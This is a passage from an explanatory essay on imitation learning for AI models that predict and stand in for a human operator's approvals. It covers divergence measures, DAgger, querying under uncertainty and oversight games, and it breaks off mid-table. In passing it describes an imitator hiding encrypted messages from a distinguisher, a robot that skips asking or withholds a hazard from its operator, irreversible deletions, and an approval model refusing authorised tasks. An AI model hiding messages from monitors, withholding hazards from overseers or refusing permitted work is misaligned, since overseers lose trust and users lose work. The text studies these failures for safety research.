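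*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing driver who steers sometimes left and sometimes right around an obstacle. If the copy's steering has to follow a single bell curve of fixed width, the best fit is centred between the two habits, and the copy drives into the obstacle. Minimising the divergence in the other direction, KL(copy ‖ operator), makes the copy settle on one side, so it loses one of the driver's two habits but doesn't crash. According to *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020), researchers often argue that this direction is safer because it keeps the copy away from behaviour unlike the demonstrations. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) hypothesises that it helps most when examples are scarce, as they usually are with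 a single operator.

Likelihood scores are also hard to interpret on their own. In Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, Jessica Taylor compares this kind of scoring, which she calls retrodiction, with adversarial training. Her example is a human who always solves Sudoku puzzles. A model that can't solve them might spread its probability over many plausible-looking grids and score badly. But a good model of an erratic person would also score badly, so the developer can't tell from a bad score whether the model has failed or the person is unpredictable.

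### Training against a distinguisher

In adversarial training, a second model, the distinguisher, classifies each answer as coming from the human or the imitator. The imitator's score rises when the distinguisher is wrong. The distinguisher trains too, so it keeps finding new differences for the imitator to remove.

This deals with the Sudoku problem. A model can easily check a completed grid even if it couldn't have completed the grid itself, so the distinguisher learns that wrong grids come from the imitator, and the developer can see that the imitation is failing. Taylor also notes that the imitator can get a good score by finding an efficient imitation of the human, if one exists, while retrodiction has no comparable guarantee.

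Adversarial training can't correct a difference that the distinguisher can't detect. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a distinguisher that can evaluate grammar but not content, which would train an imitator to write grammatical answers whether or not they were correct. Making the distinguisher more intelligent than the imitator doesn't always help. If the human produces pictures of cats, the imitator could produce similar pictures with an encrypted message hidden in the least significant bits. Those bits look random in an ordinary picture, and a well-encrypted message also looks random, so a distinguisher without the key has no effective way to tell the pictures apart.

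Retrodiction avoids this problem. If 100 bits of the human's pictures are truly random, the best model gives every pattern of those bits the same probability. A model that uses those bits to carry a message gives the human's actual bits almost no probability, so its score drops sharply. The two methods therefore have complementary weaknesses, and Taylor found neither entirely satisfactory.

### Variational methods and reversible processes

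An operator's answer usually comes at the end of steps that nobody recorded. A variational autoencoder represents these steps by a hidden variable *z*. It draws a value of *z* and then produces the answer *y* to the question *x*. To find the probability of a given answer, one would have to add up every hidden route that could lead to it, and there are usually too many. The method therefore trains a second network, *r*(*z* | *x*, *y*), to work backwards from the answer to the steps, and maximises the right-hand side of

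ln *q*(*y* | *x*) ≥ E[ln *q*(*y*, *z* | *x*) − ln *r*(*z* | *x*, *y*)],

where E is the average over values of *z* drawn from *r*. The two sides are equal only when *r* recovers the hidden steps with the right probabilities. If *r* guesses badly, the model gets a poor score even when it can produce answers exactly as the operator does.

For this reason, Taylor and colleagues say that the method can efficiently imitate a human only with "reversible" algorithms, which they consider a fairly strict limitation. As an extreme example, suppose the operator picks two large prime numbers and reports only their product. An imitator could do the same quickly, but to work backwards from the product, *r* would have to find its prime factors, and no known method does that quickly on an ordinary computer for large enough numbers. An imitator trained against a distinguisher can use any algorithm, reversible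 or not.

Taylor and colleagues ask whether extra information could make such tasks reversible. It could in the prime-number case, since the difficulty disappears if the operator records the two primes along with the product. In everyday work, the equivalent is to record the operator's intermediate steps as well as the result, such as the commands a user ran to check a branch before deleting it. This takes more recording and gives the copy only the steps the user carried out at the keyboard.

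### Starting from a language model

One operator rarely produces enough examples to train a model from scratch. A pretrained language model has already learned from many people's writing, so a developer only has to adapt it to the operator.

The easiest way to copy an operator is prompting. The developer gives the model the operator's written policy, some past decisions and the current case, then asks what the operator would decide. The model's parameters don't change, so there is no training step to measure how well it matches this operator. Prompting can work with a handful of examples, and the operator can read the policy and correct it.

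Prompting is weakest on cases that neither the policy nor the examples cover, because the model must then rely on what it learned about people in general. The policy may also conflict with the user's past decisions. For example, a policy might prohibit deleting shared branches, while the log contains three such deletions that the user approved. To predict the user's next verdict accurately, the model should give weight to the log. If the user settled on the policy after careful thought, however, the policy is better evidence of what the user endorses. The designers have to decide whether the model should predict the user's next verdict or what the user endorses, and they should state their choice in the prompt.

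Fine-tuning continues the model's training on the operator's own record, usually by maximum likelihood. The model can pick up habits that the operator never wrote down, including careless ones. With a few hundred examples, it may also memorise cases instead of learning what they have in common. One precaution is to penalise the model for moving too far from the original, as measured by KL divergence. This preserves its general knowledge, but also makes it resemble the operator less because it stays closer to the average person.

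### Why small errors accumulate

A copy that acts over many steps partly determines the situations it will face. If it edits the wrong file at step 5, step 6 starts from a state the operator would not have created, and the record may contain no example of what to do there. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

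Suppose the task has *T* steps and the copy errs with probability ε at each step for as long as it stays in situations like those in the record. In the worst case, its first error takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and every later step is wrong as well. An error at step *t* then costs *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Adding up over all the steps gives at most

ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2,

which grows in proportion to ε*T*². With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 100, this is 50.5 wrong steps. The sum overcounts a little, because a run can only go off course once, and the exact average is about 37. A copy that returned to familiar situations after every error would get only ε*T* = 1 step wrong.

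| Steps in the task | Wrong steps if the copy always recovers (ε*T*) | Wrong steps if it never recovers | General bound (ε*T*²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 11 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

The general bound of 100 means that every step is wrong. A copy with 99% accuracy can reach this bound because ε is an average over the steps. For example, a copy could always get the first move wrong but match the operator on the other 99 steps of every recorded run. Its average error on the record would be 0.01, but when run by itself it would go off course immediately and might never do anything right. High agreement with an operator's past behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how a copy will perform over a long task.

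### DAgger

The usual remedy is to collect labels in the situations that the copy reaches. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a version called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The developers first train a copy on the operator's own runs. They then let the copy run while the operator labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The developers add these labels to the earlier data, retrain on the combined set, and repeat. During the early rounds, the operator can also take some of the steps, so that a poor copy doesn't spend the whole run in situations a better one would never reach. In tests on a kart-racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, DAgger did better than earlier methods.

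If the final copy has an average error of ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost compared with the operator is at most *u*ε*T*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the operator takes over immediately afterwards. If the cost counts disagreements with the operator, *u* is at most 1, and the bound in the example above is one expected error in 100 steps. If a wrong action takes the operator five steps to undo, the bound is 5.

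If the operator can't undo the action, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the bound goes back to 100. For example, if an agent deletes the only copy of a colleague's work, the operator can't recover it, even if they know what to do next. DAgger helps with mistakes that a competent person could recover from, but irreversible ones have to be stopped before they happen.

Comparing ε*T*² with ε*T* also makes DAgger look slightly better than it is, because ε is a different error rate in each. For plain imitation, it is the error rate on the operator's own runs, while for DAgger it is the error rate on the copy's runs, where the right action may be harder to learn. The operator may also find these situations harder to label, because they have to decide what they would do after mistakes they would never have made.

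Labelling also takes a lot of the operator's time. Even under favourable assumptions, the number of rounds in the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to *T*, and each round has up to *T* steps to label. Ignoring constants, *T* = 100 means up to 10,000 labels, or about 170 hours at a minute each. Christiano's random review of live decisions also uses labels from the copy's own runs but needs far fewer.

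### When plain imitation is enough

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives conditions under which a system that learns only from recorded runs has a shortfall relative to the operator that grows at most linearly with *T*. Researchers had long assumed that the growth would be quadratic. The conditions are that training uses log-probabilities, the operator always acts the same way in the same situation, and a single set of parameters covers every step. Without further assumptions, no method that queries the operator during training can improve on the linear bound. The log-probabilities of the steps in a run add up to that of the whole run, so the training fits entire runs rather than isolated choices.

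Human operators don't fit these conditions well. A user who approves the same kind of request nine times out of ten isn't consistent, and Foster and colleagues show that quadratic growth can be unavoidable for inconsistent experts. Their main results also assume that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues found that when none does, the trained model can be worse than the best model available by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. This holds for every method that minimises a sum of step-by-step errors, including those that query the expert during training. Better methods exist in principle, but the one that removes the problem entirely takes far too much computation.

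A model can fall short of the operator because it has too little capacity or because it lacks information, and Rohatgi and colleagues mention both causes. Missing information is hard to avoid with an operator model, because the operator may, for example, have spoken to the colleague whose branch the agent is about to delete. The log then shows the operator keeping some old branches and deleting others for no visible reason, and the model can't learn the reason from more training on the same log.

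### Copying in language-model agents

Experiments with coding agents show the drift. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to copy a larger one as it fixed bugs in real software. For the smaller model, they measured KL(copy ‖ teacher) in the situations it reached by itself. When it trained only on the teacher's runs, the divergence fell from 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to about 0.126 as training continued. With a version of DAgger, the divergence stayed near 0.10.

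In this version, a random draw at each turn decides whether the teacher or the copy acts, and the teacher's share shrinks during training. The teacher labels every turn, including those where the copy acted. The smaller copy solved 27.3% of 466 test problems, compared with 22.9% after training on the teacher's runs alone, a gain of about 20 problems. The larger copy solved 29.8%, compared with 23.4%, a gain of about 30 problems. On a separate set of 100 problems, the smaller copy solved only two more.

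Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, had the copy begin each task and the teacher take over at a random turn to finish it. In one run, the copy spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the teacher took over, found it and fixed it. The researchers trained only on the teacher's part of each run, and kept only the runs whose final code passed the tests. This gave relative improvements over plain imitation of 14% for a smaller model and 13% for a larger one. Some runs that passed the tests still contained long stretches in which the copy read file after file, and training on them made the model worse, so the team also removed any run with the same action three times in a row or twenty consecutive file-reading commands.

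These experiments are good evidence that copies drift and that labels on their own runs help. They are weaker evidence about copying a person, because the teacher in both was another language model, which can easily label thousands of runs. Lauffer and colleagues trained their smaller model on 8,943 runs, and a human who spent 20 minutes on each would need almost 3,000 hours. Both teams also judged success by whether the software worked, but an operator model has to match one person's judgement on questions that software tests can't settle.

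### The robot that always fails

More labels don't help if the system is unable to do what the operator does. Christiano made this objection in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. He wrote that a copying system is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't plan to take over the world unless its user would have done so in its place. But a machine that surpasses people in many respects may still be unable to match them exactly in any complicated task, and then it matters how training scores imperfect copies.

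Christiano's example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a human. The human usually stacks them in about three seconds but occasionally knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the human's failure. In Christiano's version the human succeeds 95% of the time, but using 90% instead makes the arithmetic simple.

| | Human | Robot that always fails | Robot that always stacks slowly |
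|---|---|---|---|
| Quick success | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slow success | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| KL(robot ‖ human) | – | 2.3 | infinite |

If the robot always fails, the sum has only one term, and the divergence is 1 × ln(1/0.1) = ln 10 ≈ 2.3. If the robot ever succeeds slowly, even once in a million attempts, the divergence is infinite, because the human's probability of succeeding slowly is zero and appears in the denominator. The robot therefore minimizes its divergence from a skilled human by knocking the blocks over every time.

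Other measures of how closely the robot copies the human also fail to favour slow stacking over failure. The robot and the human do the same thing 10% of the time if the robot always fails, and never if it stacks slowly. A distinguisher that sees equal numbers of attempts by each is right 95% of the time against the failing robot and 100% of the time against the slow one, so adversarial training also favours failure. KL(human ‖ robot), the direction that maximum likelihood uses, is infinite whatever the robot does, because the robot never succeeds quickly, so it doesn't favour either option.

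The result is similar even if the human occasionally stacks slowly. Suppose the human does so once in a thousand attempts and still fails 10% of the time. The divergence from robot to human is then smallest when the robot stacks the blocks in 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1), or about 1%, of its attempts and fails in the other 99%. Minimizing this divergence looked safer for the racing driver because it keeps the copy from doing things the operator wouldn't do, but here it usually prevents the robot from stacking the blocks, which is the useful thing it can do.

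The objection is weaker when the model can do what the operator does. A strong language model can write most of the commands a user would type, and the difference in speed doesn't matter. The objection is still important for tasks at the edge of the model's ability. If a programmer sometimes solves a hard problem elegantly and sometimes gives up, a model that can only solve it clumsily may match the programmer best by giving up. The developer would want the clumsy solution, but the record of the programmer's work doesn't include one.

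### Three repairs and their costs

One solution is to have the robot imitate a human who is helped by an AI system with the same limits as the robot. For instance, the human might choose where each block goes while the assistant moves the blocks at the robot's pace. The demonstrations are then slow but successful, and the robot can reproduce them. Christiano also proposed assisted demonstrations for tasks that people do badly by hand, and in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* he suggested that the resulting performance could go far beyond unaided human ability. However, the developers need a trustworthy assistant first, and any fault in it becomes part of what the new system copies. An assistant that makes the human much more capable also makes the human harder to match, which was the original problem.

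In the second repair, "meeting halfway", the operator adapts to the machine. The Arbital post that proposes it describes Hugh, the human; Arthur, the system in training; and Eva, a distinguisher. Arthur and Hugh each try to pass for the other, though Hugh always completes the task. In the block-stacking example, Eva would soon learn to identify Hugh by his quick stacking, so he slows down. Once Hugh reliably succeeds in ten seconds, Arthur can match him exactly, and the divergence is zero.

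Christiano's video-game example shows why Hugh has to know what Eva has learned. A human player sometimes collects a star, which the machine can't learn to do. Eva learns the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. The machine then trains to collect stars but never manages it. It may end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as well as the human in other ways. Hugh fixes this by looking at Eva's rule, no longer collecting stars, and having Eva train again. He repeats this until Eva's rules involve only things both players can do.

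This repair takes a lot of work. Eva has to be able to tell success from failure, and her model has to be clear enough for Hugh to understand and respond to. When the finished system consults a human, everything pauses while Hugh studies the situation and produces his own action without seeing Arthur's. The method can also achieve only what both Hugh and Arthur can do, which Christiano calls the intersection of their abilities. This can be less than either can do alone. For example, if Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, a system limited to what both can do can't move at all.

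When Hugh stacks slowly to help the machine learn, the record doesn't accurately predict how he would stack if left alone. He has thought about what the machine should do and demonstrated that, so the record is closer to what he endorses than an ordinary log would be. It also takes more effort to make, because he has to produce every example deliberately.

The third repair replaces matching with ratings, as in Christiano's approval-directed agent. The rater can give slow stacking 8 out of 10 and failure 0, even though no human ever stacked the blocks that way. Christiano thought that falling back on some form of maximisation was sensible, and that it was the only response researchers really understood. In another form of maximisation, the system infers the human's goal from the demonstrations and pursues it.

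Training on ratings requires a separate supply of careful judgements. It also removes the limit that made copying attractive, because a system that searches for high ratings can find actions that the rater overrates. Developers of language models try to keep part of that limit by training for reward while keeping the KL divergence from the new model to the original one low. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) describes this method and reports that it is unreliable for an advanced agent when the original model is itself a learned predictor of a trusted policy.

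## Recognising unfamiliar cases and asking the operator

An imitator can avoid some mistakes by asking the operator to decide before it acts. Unlike Christiano's random reviews, which come after the system has acted, this can prevent an irreversible mistake, provided the system recognises that it needs to ask.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a user will delete an old branch and a 50% chance that they will archive it. The user may actually choose each option about half the time, in which case more data will only confirm the estimate. Or the user may have a consistent preference that the model can't yet identify, because the record fits both someone who nearly always deletes such branches and someone who hardly ever does. In that case, a single answer from the user would mostly resolve the uncertainty.

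Entropy can separate these situations. It measures how unpredictable a choice is, in bits, and is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. If a model keeps several equally likely hypotheses about the operator, its ignorance of the operator is

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions.

| | Chance of deletion, hypothesis 1 | Chance of deletion, hypothesis 2 | Average | Total entropy | Operator's variability | Model's ignorance |
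|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable user | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Unfamiliar user | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

A system that looks only at the average prediction can't tell these users apart. Nguyen and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers*, show why this leads to endless queries. In their example, teacher A tells an agent to take action 1 in a certain situation, and teacher B tells it to take action 2. The actions are equally good, but the teachers have different preferences. An agent that has learned to imitate both teachers gives each action a probability of one half. If it asks whenever its prediction is uncertain, it will ask every time this situation comes up, because the answers will never make it more certain. One operator whose choices vary from day to day would cause the same problem.

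Both experiments used computer programs as teachers. In the first, the agent could move only right or down on a five-by-five grid, so every route reached the goal and the best policy never asked for help. Agents that asked when their predicted actions were uncertain kept asking when a teacher's choices varied or the teachers disagreed. The second, harder task was to follow written directions through photographed buildings. One such agent asked at 30.5% of steps with a consistent teacher and 38.9% with a random one.

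Measuring the model's ignorance directly would avoid the problem, but it takes a lot of computation. With few samples, the estimate rose during training when the teachers disagreed, although real ignorance should fall. It took about 50 samples for the estimate to start falling as it should. In Nguyen and Daumé's own method, the agent asks a teacher when it predicts that it won't make enough progress towards its goal. Its query rate rose only from 27.8% to 29.6% with the random teacher, but the teachers had to report the remaining distance to the goal.

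Progress doesn't show whether an operator would permit an action, though it is a reasonable test for navigation, where either route will do. A query can also be worthwhile even when it teaches the model nothing general. If a user's choices depend on conversations missing from the log, the user can still give the right answer for each branch when asked, even though the model will be just as uncertain about the next one.

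### Knowing what the model knows

In "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, the learner responds to each case with either an answer or "I don't know". If it says "I don't know", it then sees the operator's response. With probability at least 1 − δ, all its answers must be within ε of the correct ones. The number of "I don't know" replies must also stay below a limit that is polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem. The cases can arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, so the guarantee still holds under distribution shift.

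The simplest KWIK learner keeps a list of possible rules. It answers when they all give the same answer and asks the operator when they don't. After the two hundred approved deletions on the user's own machine, the list still includes a rule that allows deleting any old branch and a rule that allows it only on that machine. These rules give different answers for the first request to delete a branch on the server, so the learner asks, and the operator's reply eliminates one of them. Starting with *H* rules, the learner needs at most *H* − 1 queries.

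This works only if the list contains the correct rule and the user follows it consistently, because one careless answer can eliminate the correct rule. If the user's answers vary, a KWIK learner can estimate probabilities instead, but that takes many more queries. To estimate a single approval rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, a standard bound requires 738 answers about the same kind of case. The learner then stops asking about that kind of case, even if the rate is 50%.

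Rare exceptions also require many queries. Suppose the learner knows that exactly one of a thousand branches must not be deleted. Until it finds that branch, any branch it hasn't asked about could be the one, so it may need 999 queries. A learner allowed one mistake would approve every deletion and be wrong once. KWIK doesn't permit that mistake, which is reasonable if the branch holds the only copy of someone's work.

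### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a test for doubtful cases to an existing model. Suppose the developers have 99 recorded operator verdicts that the model didn't train on. They score each verdict as 1 minus the probability the model gave it, so a surprising verdict gets a high score. For 95% coverage, they take the 95th smallest score as a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the system will keep any verdict with a predicted probability of at least 0.3 in a new case.

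If the model gives a new request a probability of 0.9 for yes and 0.1 for no, only "yes" remains, and the system can act on it. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, both verdicts remain, so the system asks the operator. The remaining verdicts will include the operator's actual verdict at least 95% of the time, however poor the model is, but a poor model will leave both verdicts more often.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means the recorded cases and the new one are equally likely to have come in any order. This condition fails when an agent starts a new kind of work, or when a blocked action leads it to propose something unusual. Developers can refresh the recorded cases with a random sample of live decisions, but the threshold will be out of date until enough new cases arrive.

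The coverage guarantee is also only an average over all requests. With a 93% approval rate like the one Anthropic reports, a system that always answered "yes" would satisfy a 90% guarantee while missing every refusal. The developers can set a separate threshold for refusals, but 95% coverage requires at least 19 recorded refusals, or about 270 requests at a 7% refusal rate. Conformal prediction also doesn't separate the operator's variability from the model's lack of information, so an operator who approves half of similar requests will keep getting queries about them.

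### The conservative Bayesian imitator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that learns while it works and asks the operator only when plausible models of the operator disagree. Earlier guarantees for imitation learning, including DAgger's, assume that the learner can restart its task many times. Their guarantee covers tasks that can't be restarted, such as the work of a sales representative, who can't start over with a client.

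1. It starts with a list of candidate operator models, each with a prior weight. The list can be infinite, as long as its members can be numbered, and the weights add up to one.
2. Whenever the operator chooses an action, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The imitator's own actions don't count as evidence.
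3. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and every model ranked above it.
4. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives to that action.
5. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. The remainder is the probability of a query, and if a query occurs, the operator chooses the action.

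Given the history so far, *h*, the imitator takes action *a* on its own with probability min π(*a* | *h*), where the minimum is over the kept models. The query probability is θ(*h*) = 1 − Σ min π(*a* | *h*), summed over the actions.

Suppose four models have weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and α is 0.05. The third stays, because 0.09 is well above 0.05 × 0.99, which is about 0.05. The fourth goes, because 0.01 is below 0.05 × 1. The remaining three make these predictions about the old branches:

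| Operator model | Weight | Delete | List only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lowest probability | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The imitator deletes the branches with probability 0.1, lists them with probability 0.1 and asks the operator with probability 0.8. If it used the weighted average of the three models instead, it would delete them about 80% of the time. Variability in the operator's choices doesn't trigger queries on its own. If all three models gave each action a probability of 0.5, the lowest probabilities for the two actions would add up to one and the imitator would never ask.

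If the true model is among those kept, the lowest probability for an action can't be higher than the operator's probability of taking it. Suppose the third model is the true one, so the operator would delete the branches 10% of the time. The total chance of deletion is then 0.1 from the imitator acting alone plus 0.8 × 0.1 from queries, or 0.18. In general, the chance of any action at each step is at most 1 + θ times what it would be under the operator. These factors multiply across steps, so ten steps with θ = 0.8 could make a bad sequence of actions up to 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times as likely. The safety of the imitator therefore depends on θ falling.

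### What the theorems guarantee

The theorem on query frequency, called Limited Querying, states that

E[Σ θ(*h*)³] ≤ |*A*| α⁻³ (24*w*⁻¹ + 12).

The sum covers every time step, |*A*| is the number of available actions, and *w* is the prior weight of the true operator model. The expectation is over the possible outcomes of running the imitator. Because the sum is finite, the query probability tends to zero. The imitator may still make infinitely many queries, as long as they become less frequent.

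Another theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, the true model always stays among those kept. This favours a very small α, but a smaller α weakens the limit on queries.

The theorem on unlikely events is called Preserving Unlikeliness. Fix a number of steps *t*, and let *B* be any event in the actions and observations of those steps, such as the loss of a colleague's work. Let *p* be the probability of *B* if the operator chose every action, and let *D* be the event that *B* happens and the true model always stays among those kept. Suppose also that the operator and the environment respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Then, when the imitator runs,

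P(*D*) ≤ *t*²*s* / [log(*t*²*s* / (27*p*)) − 3 log log(1 + *t*^(2/3) *s*^(1/3) / (3*p*^(1/3)))]³,

where *s* is the right-hand side of the first theorem, |*A*| α⁻³ (24*w*⁻¹ + 12). As *p* approaches zero, so does the bound.

The bound falls extremely slowly as *p* shrinks. Suppose there are two actions, *w* = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, which gives a 99% probability that the true model always stays among those kept. Then *s* is about 5 × 10¹⁵. Over a thousand steps, the bound falls below 1, and so becomes informative, only if *p* is smaller than one in 10 to the power of seven million. The theorem establishes that an imitator can preserve unlikeliness in a world without resets, but a developer can't use it to certify a real system. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and are unsure whether it can be improved.

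The imitator did much better in a toy example. A program played a travel agency employee who chose the features of restaurants for three fussy clients, who would leave if the pattern of recommendations was clearly wrong. The imitator started with about half a million models of the employee, one of which was her true policy. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it made an average of 487 queries, or about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

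### When the true operator isn't on the list

All these theorems assume that the true operator's policy is on the list. In theory, the list could contain every policy that a computer program can produce, with shorter programs getting more weight. A policy that needs a long program would then start with a very small *w*, and once α is set small enough for that *w*, the bound on the number of queries grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/*w*. Cohen and colleagues suggest having the operator make a series of choices before the imitator starts acting, which would usually raise the true model's weight. But they have no general method for estimating *w*, and they accept that a computational model will never match the real person exactly.

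In practice, the list might consist of a few language models fine-tuned on the same log. Suppose the user has just heard from a colleague that an old branch is still in use and would now certainly keep it, but the models don't have this information. They assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.9 to deleting the branch, and 0.1, 0.15 and 0.1 to keeping it. The lowest values are 0.85 and 0.1, so the imitator deletes the branch 85% of the time, keeps it 10% of the time and asks only 5% of the time. It rarely asks because the models agree, and they agree because they all lack the same fact.

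Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that the imitator will stay safe if the best model on the list gives bad events a low probability, but they leave this to future research. Such a result wouldn't help in the branch example, where even the best model gives the deletion a high probability. The condition that the operator responds the same way regardless of who chose the last action may also fail, for instance if too many queries make the operator careless.

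### Weighing the cost of a query

A system can also group its queries to interrupt the operator less often. Cohen and colleagues describe an experiment in which an imitator starts asking when its estimated error rises above one threshold and continues until the estimate drops below a lower one. The operator answers more queries in total, but in fewer sessions.

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, include a penalty for asking in the agent's objective. At each step, an already trained system proposes an action. A control layer added to the system chooses to "play", which carries out the action, or "ask", and the operator simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The operator can replace the action or shut the system down only if the layer asks and the operator oversees, so safety depends on the agent asking.

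In the main version, the agent and the operator receive the same reward,

*R* = −λ[unsafe action] − *c*ₐ[agent asks] − *c*ₒ[operator oversees],

where each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If oversight makes a risky action safe and nothing later depends on the choice, asking is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds (*c*ₐ + *c*ₒ)/λ. In one of their tests, both costs were 0.1 and the penalty λ was 50, which gives a threshold of 0.4%. The designers therefore largely determine how often the agent asks by choosing these numbers.

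Overman and Bayati prove that if the agent gains by playing instead of asking, this can't make the operator worse off, provided two conditions hold. A single shared function must capture how each player gains from changing its own policy, and being asked must bring the operator no separate benefit. When both players have the same reward, the result is immediate, as they acknowledge. A second theorem says that if some pair of policies is completely safe, the safe pair with the lowest oversight cost is stable, meaning neither player can reduce that cost alone without giving up safety. A third says that if each correction loses at most ε of the original task's value, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's rewards relative to the current one's.

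The shared reward requires designers to specify which actions are unsafe in every situation. When permission depends on what a user meant, designers would have to write down much of what an operator model is supposed to learn.

In the first experiment, a system had learned an efficient route across a grid, and the researchers then put lava in its way. The simulated overseer could only pick a random action that avoided the lava. After training, the agent and overseer caused no violations, and each intervened at about 28% of steps. The second experiment used 144 scenarios with ambiguous instructions. In one, the agent was told to place a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange, but not how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. The agent learned to ask at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones.

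The "human" in this second experiment was also a language model, trained alongside the agent, that learned to oversee at 99.8% of risky steps. A real operator might not be available at those moments, or might not spot the problem when asked. The agent also learned from penalties for simulated violations, which in real use would mean letting some harm happen first.

### When the agent knows something the operator doesn't

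An operator may also ignore a query because the proposal looks fine. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) extends the game to cases where each side has private information. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. The robot doesn't know how much the operator values safety compared with speed.

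The operator values the grasp at +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, so the grasp's expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, and she would let the robot continue if it asked. Asking has a value of −100, and the robot predicts that it would change nothing, so it carries out the dangerous grasp without asking.

The outcome changes if the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. The operator can then infer from the query that the shelf is unsafe, and she stops the grasp. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that she is an operator who would want to stop it, so it expects a gain of 0.5 × 840 − 100 = 320 from asking. Asking is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 100/840, or about 12%, however likely she thought a hazard was beforehand. Without the shared understanding,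 she would intervene only if she also thought the chance of a hazard was above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

If an agent requests permission for every command, a request alone gives the user no reason to think that a command is unusual. This is a good argument against asking about everything. An agent that knows a colleague updated a branch yesterday should say so when it asks, so the user doesn't have to infer it.

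Over repeated rounds, the operator could learn from the accidents, since 90% of hazardous grasps topple the stack or drop the item. Alternatively, the robot could give up some reward to ask once, even though she will ignore the warning, so that she takes it into account next time. Tong shows that always asking about hazards can then be better than never asking, but doesn't work out the best policy over many rounds. The results are mathematical and assume that the robot and operator have the same reward. A robot whose reward depended only on speed could gain by not mentioning the bracket.

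### Model approvers that can escalate

An approval model can handle clear requests and pass unclear ones to a person. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (*The Agent Knew*, 2026) tested this on requests from agents doing simulated tasks, such as exporting data or granting access, where a single fact determines whether an action is allowed. A monitor used the agents' internal activations to flag suspicious actions. The system tried to steer an agent away from the first flagged action and sent any later ones to an approver before they ran. In the main experiments, the approver was a program that applied each scenario's permission rule.

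The researchers then gave logged requests to a language model, which saw the conversation and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's private reasoning. When told to refuse anything unclear, the model agreed with the program on 61% of 521 requests. It approved 65 that the program had denied, none of them unsafe, and refused 139 that the program had approved. In the worst case, these refusals would have left 15% of authorised tasks unfinished for one agent, compared with 0.5% under the program.

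When the model could also escalate, it escalated 25% of 608 requests, ranging from 18% to 33% across the four agents. For the agent that had lost the most work, the worst-case share of unfinished tasks fell to 4%. The model approved no harmful action on 87 new requests reserved for the main test. The same permission program answered the escalated requests, although Fayyazi and colleagues describe them as going to a person. The results are worst-case estimates from logged requests. The team didn't test a live system, where an escalation could change what the agent did next and a person could be slow or mistaken.

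The 25% is a share of the requests that reached the approver, so a person would see a much smaller share of the agents' actions. Actions the monitor missed never reached the approver. For one agent, about 60% of unauthorised tasks still ended in a violation, whether the permission program or the language model handled the requests.

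## How accurately individual choices can be predicted

If an operator approves almost everything, a model that always predicts approval will agree with nearly all of the operator's verdicts, so high overall accuracy is weak evidence that a model can decide in the operator's place. A developer also needs to know how often the model is wrong about refusals, how far to trust its confidence, and how consistent the operator is.

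### Refusals, confidence and repeated answers

Suppose the operator would refuse 30 of 1,000 requests. One model approves every request. A second model refuses 24 of those 30, but it also refuses 60 of the 970 requests the operator would approve.

| | Always approves | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% | 93.4% |
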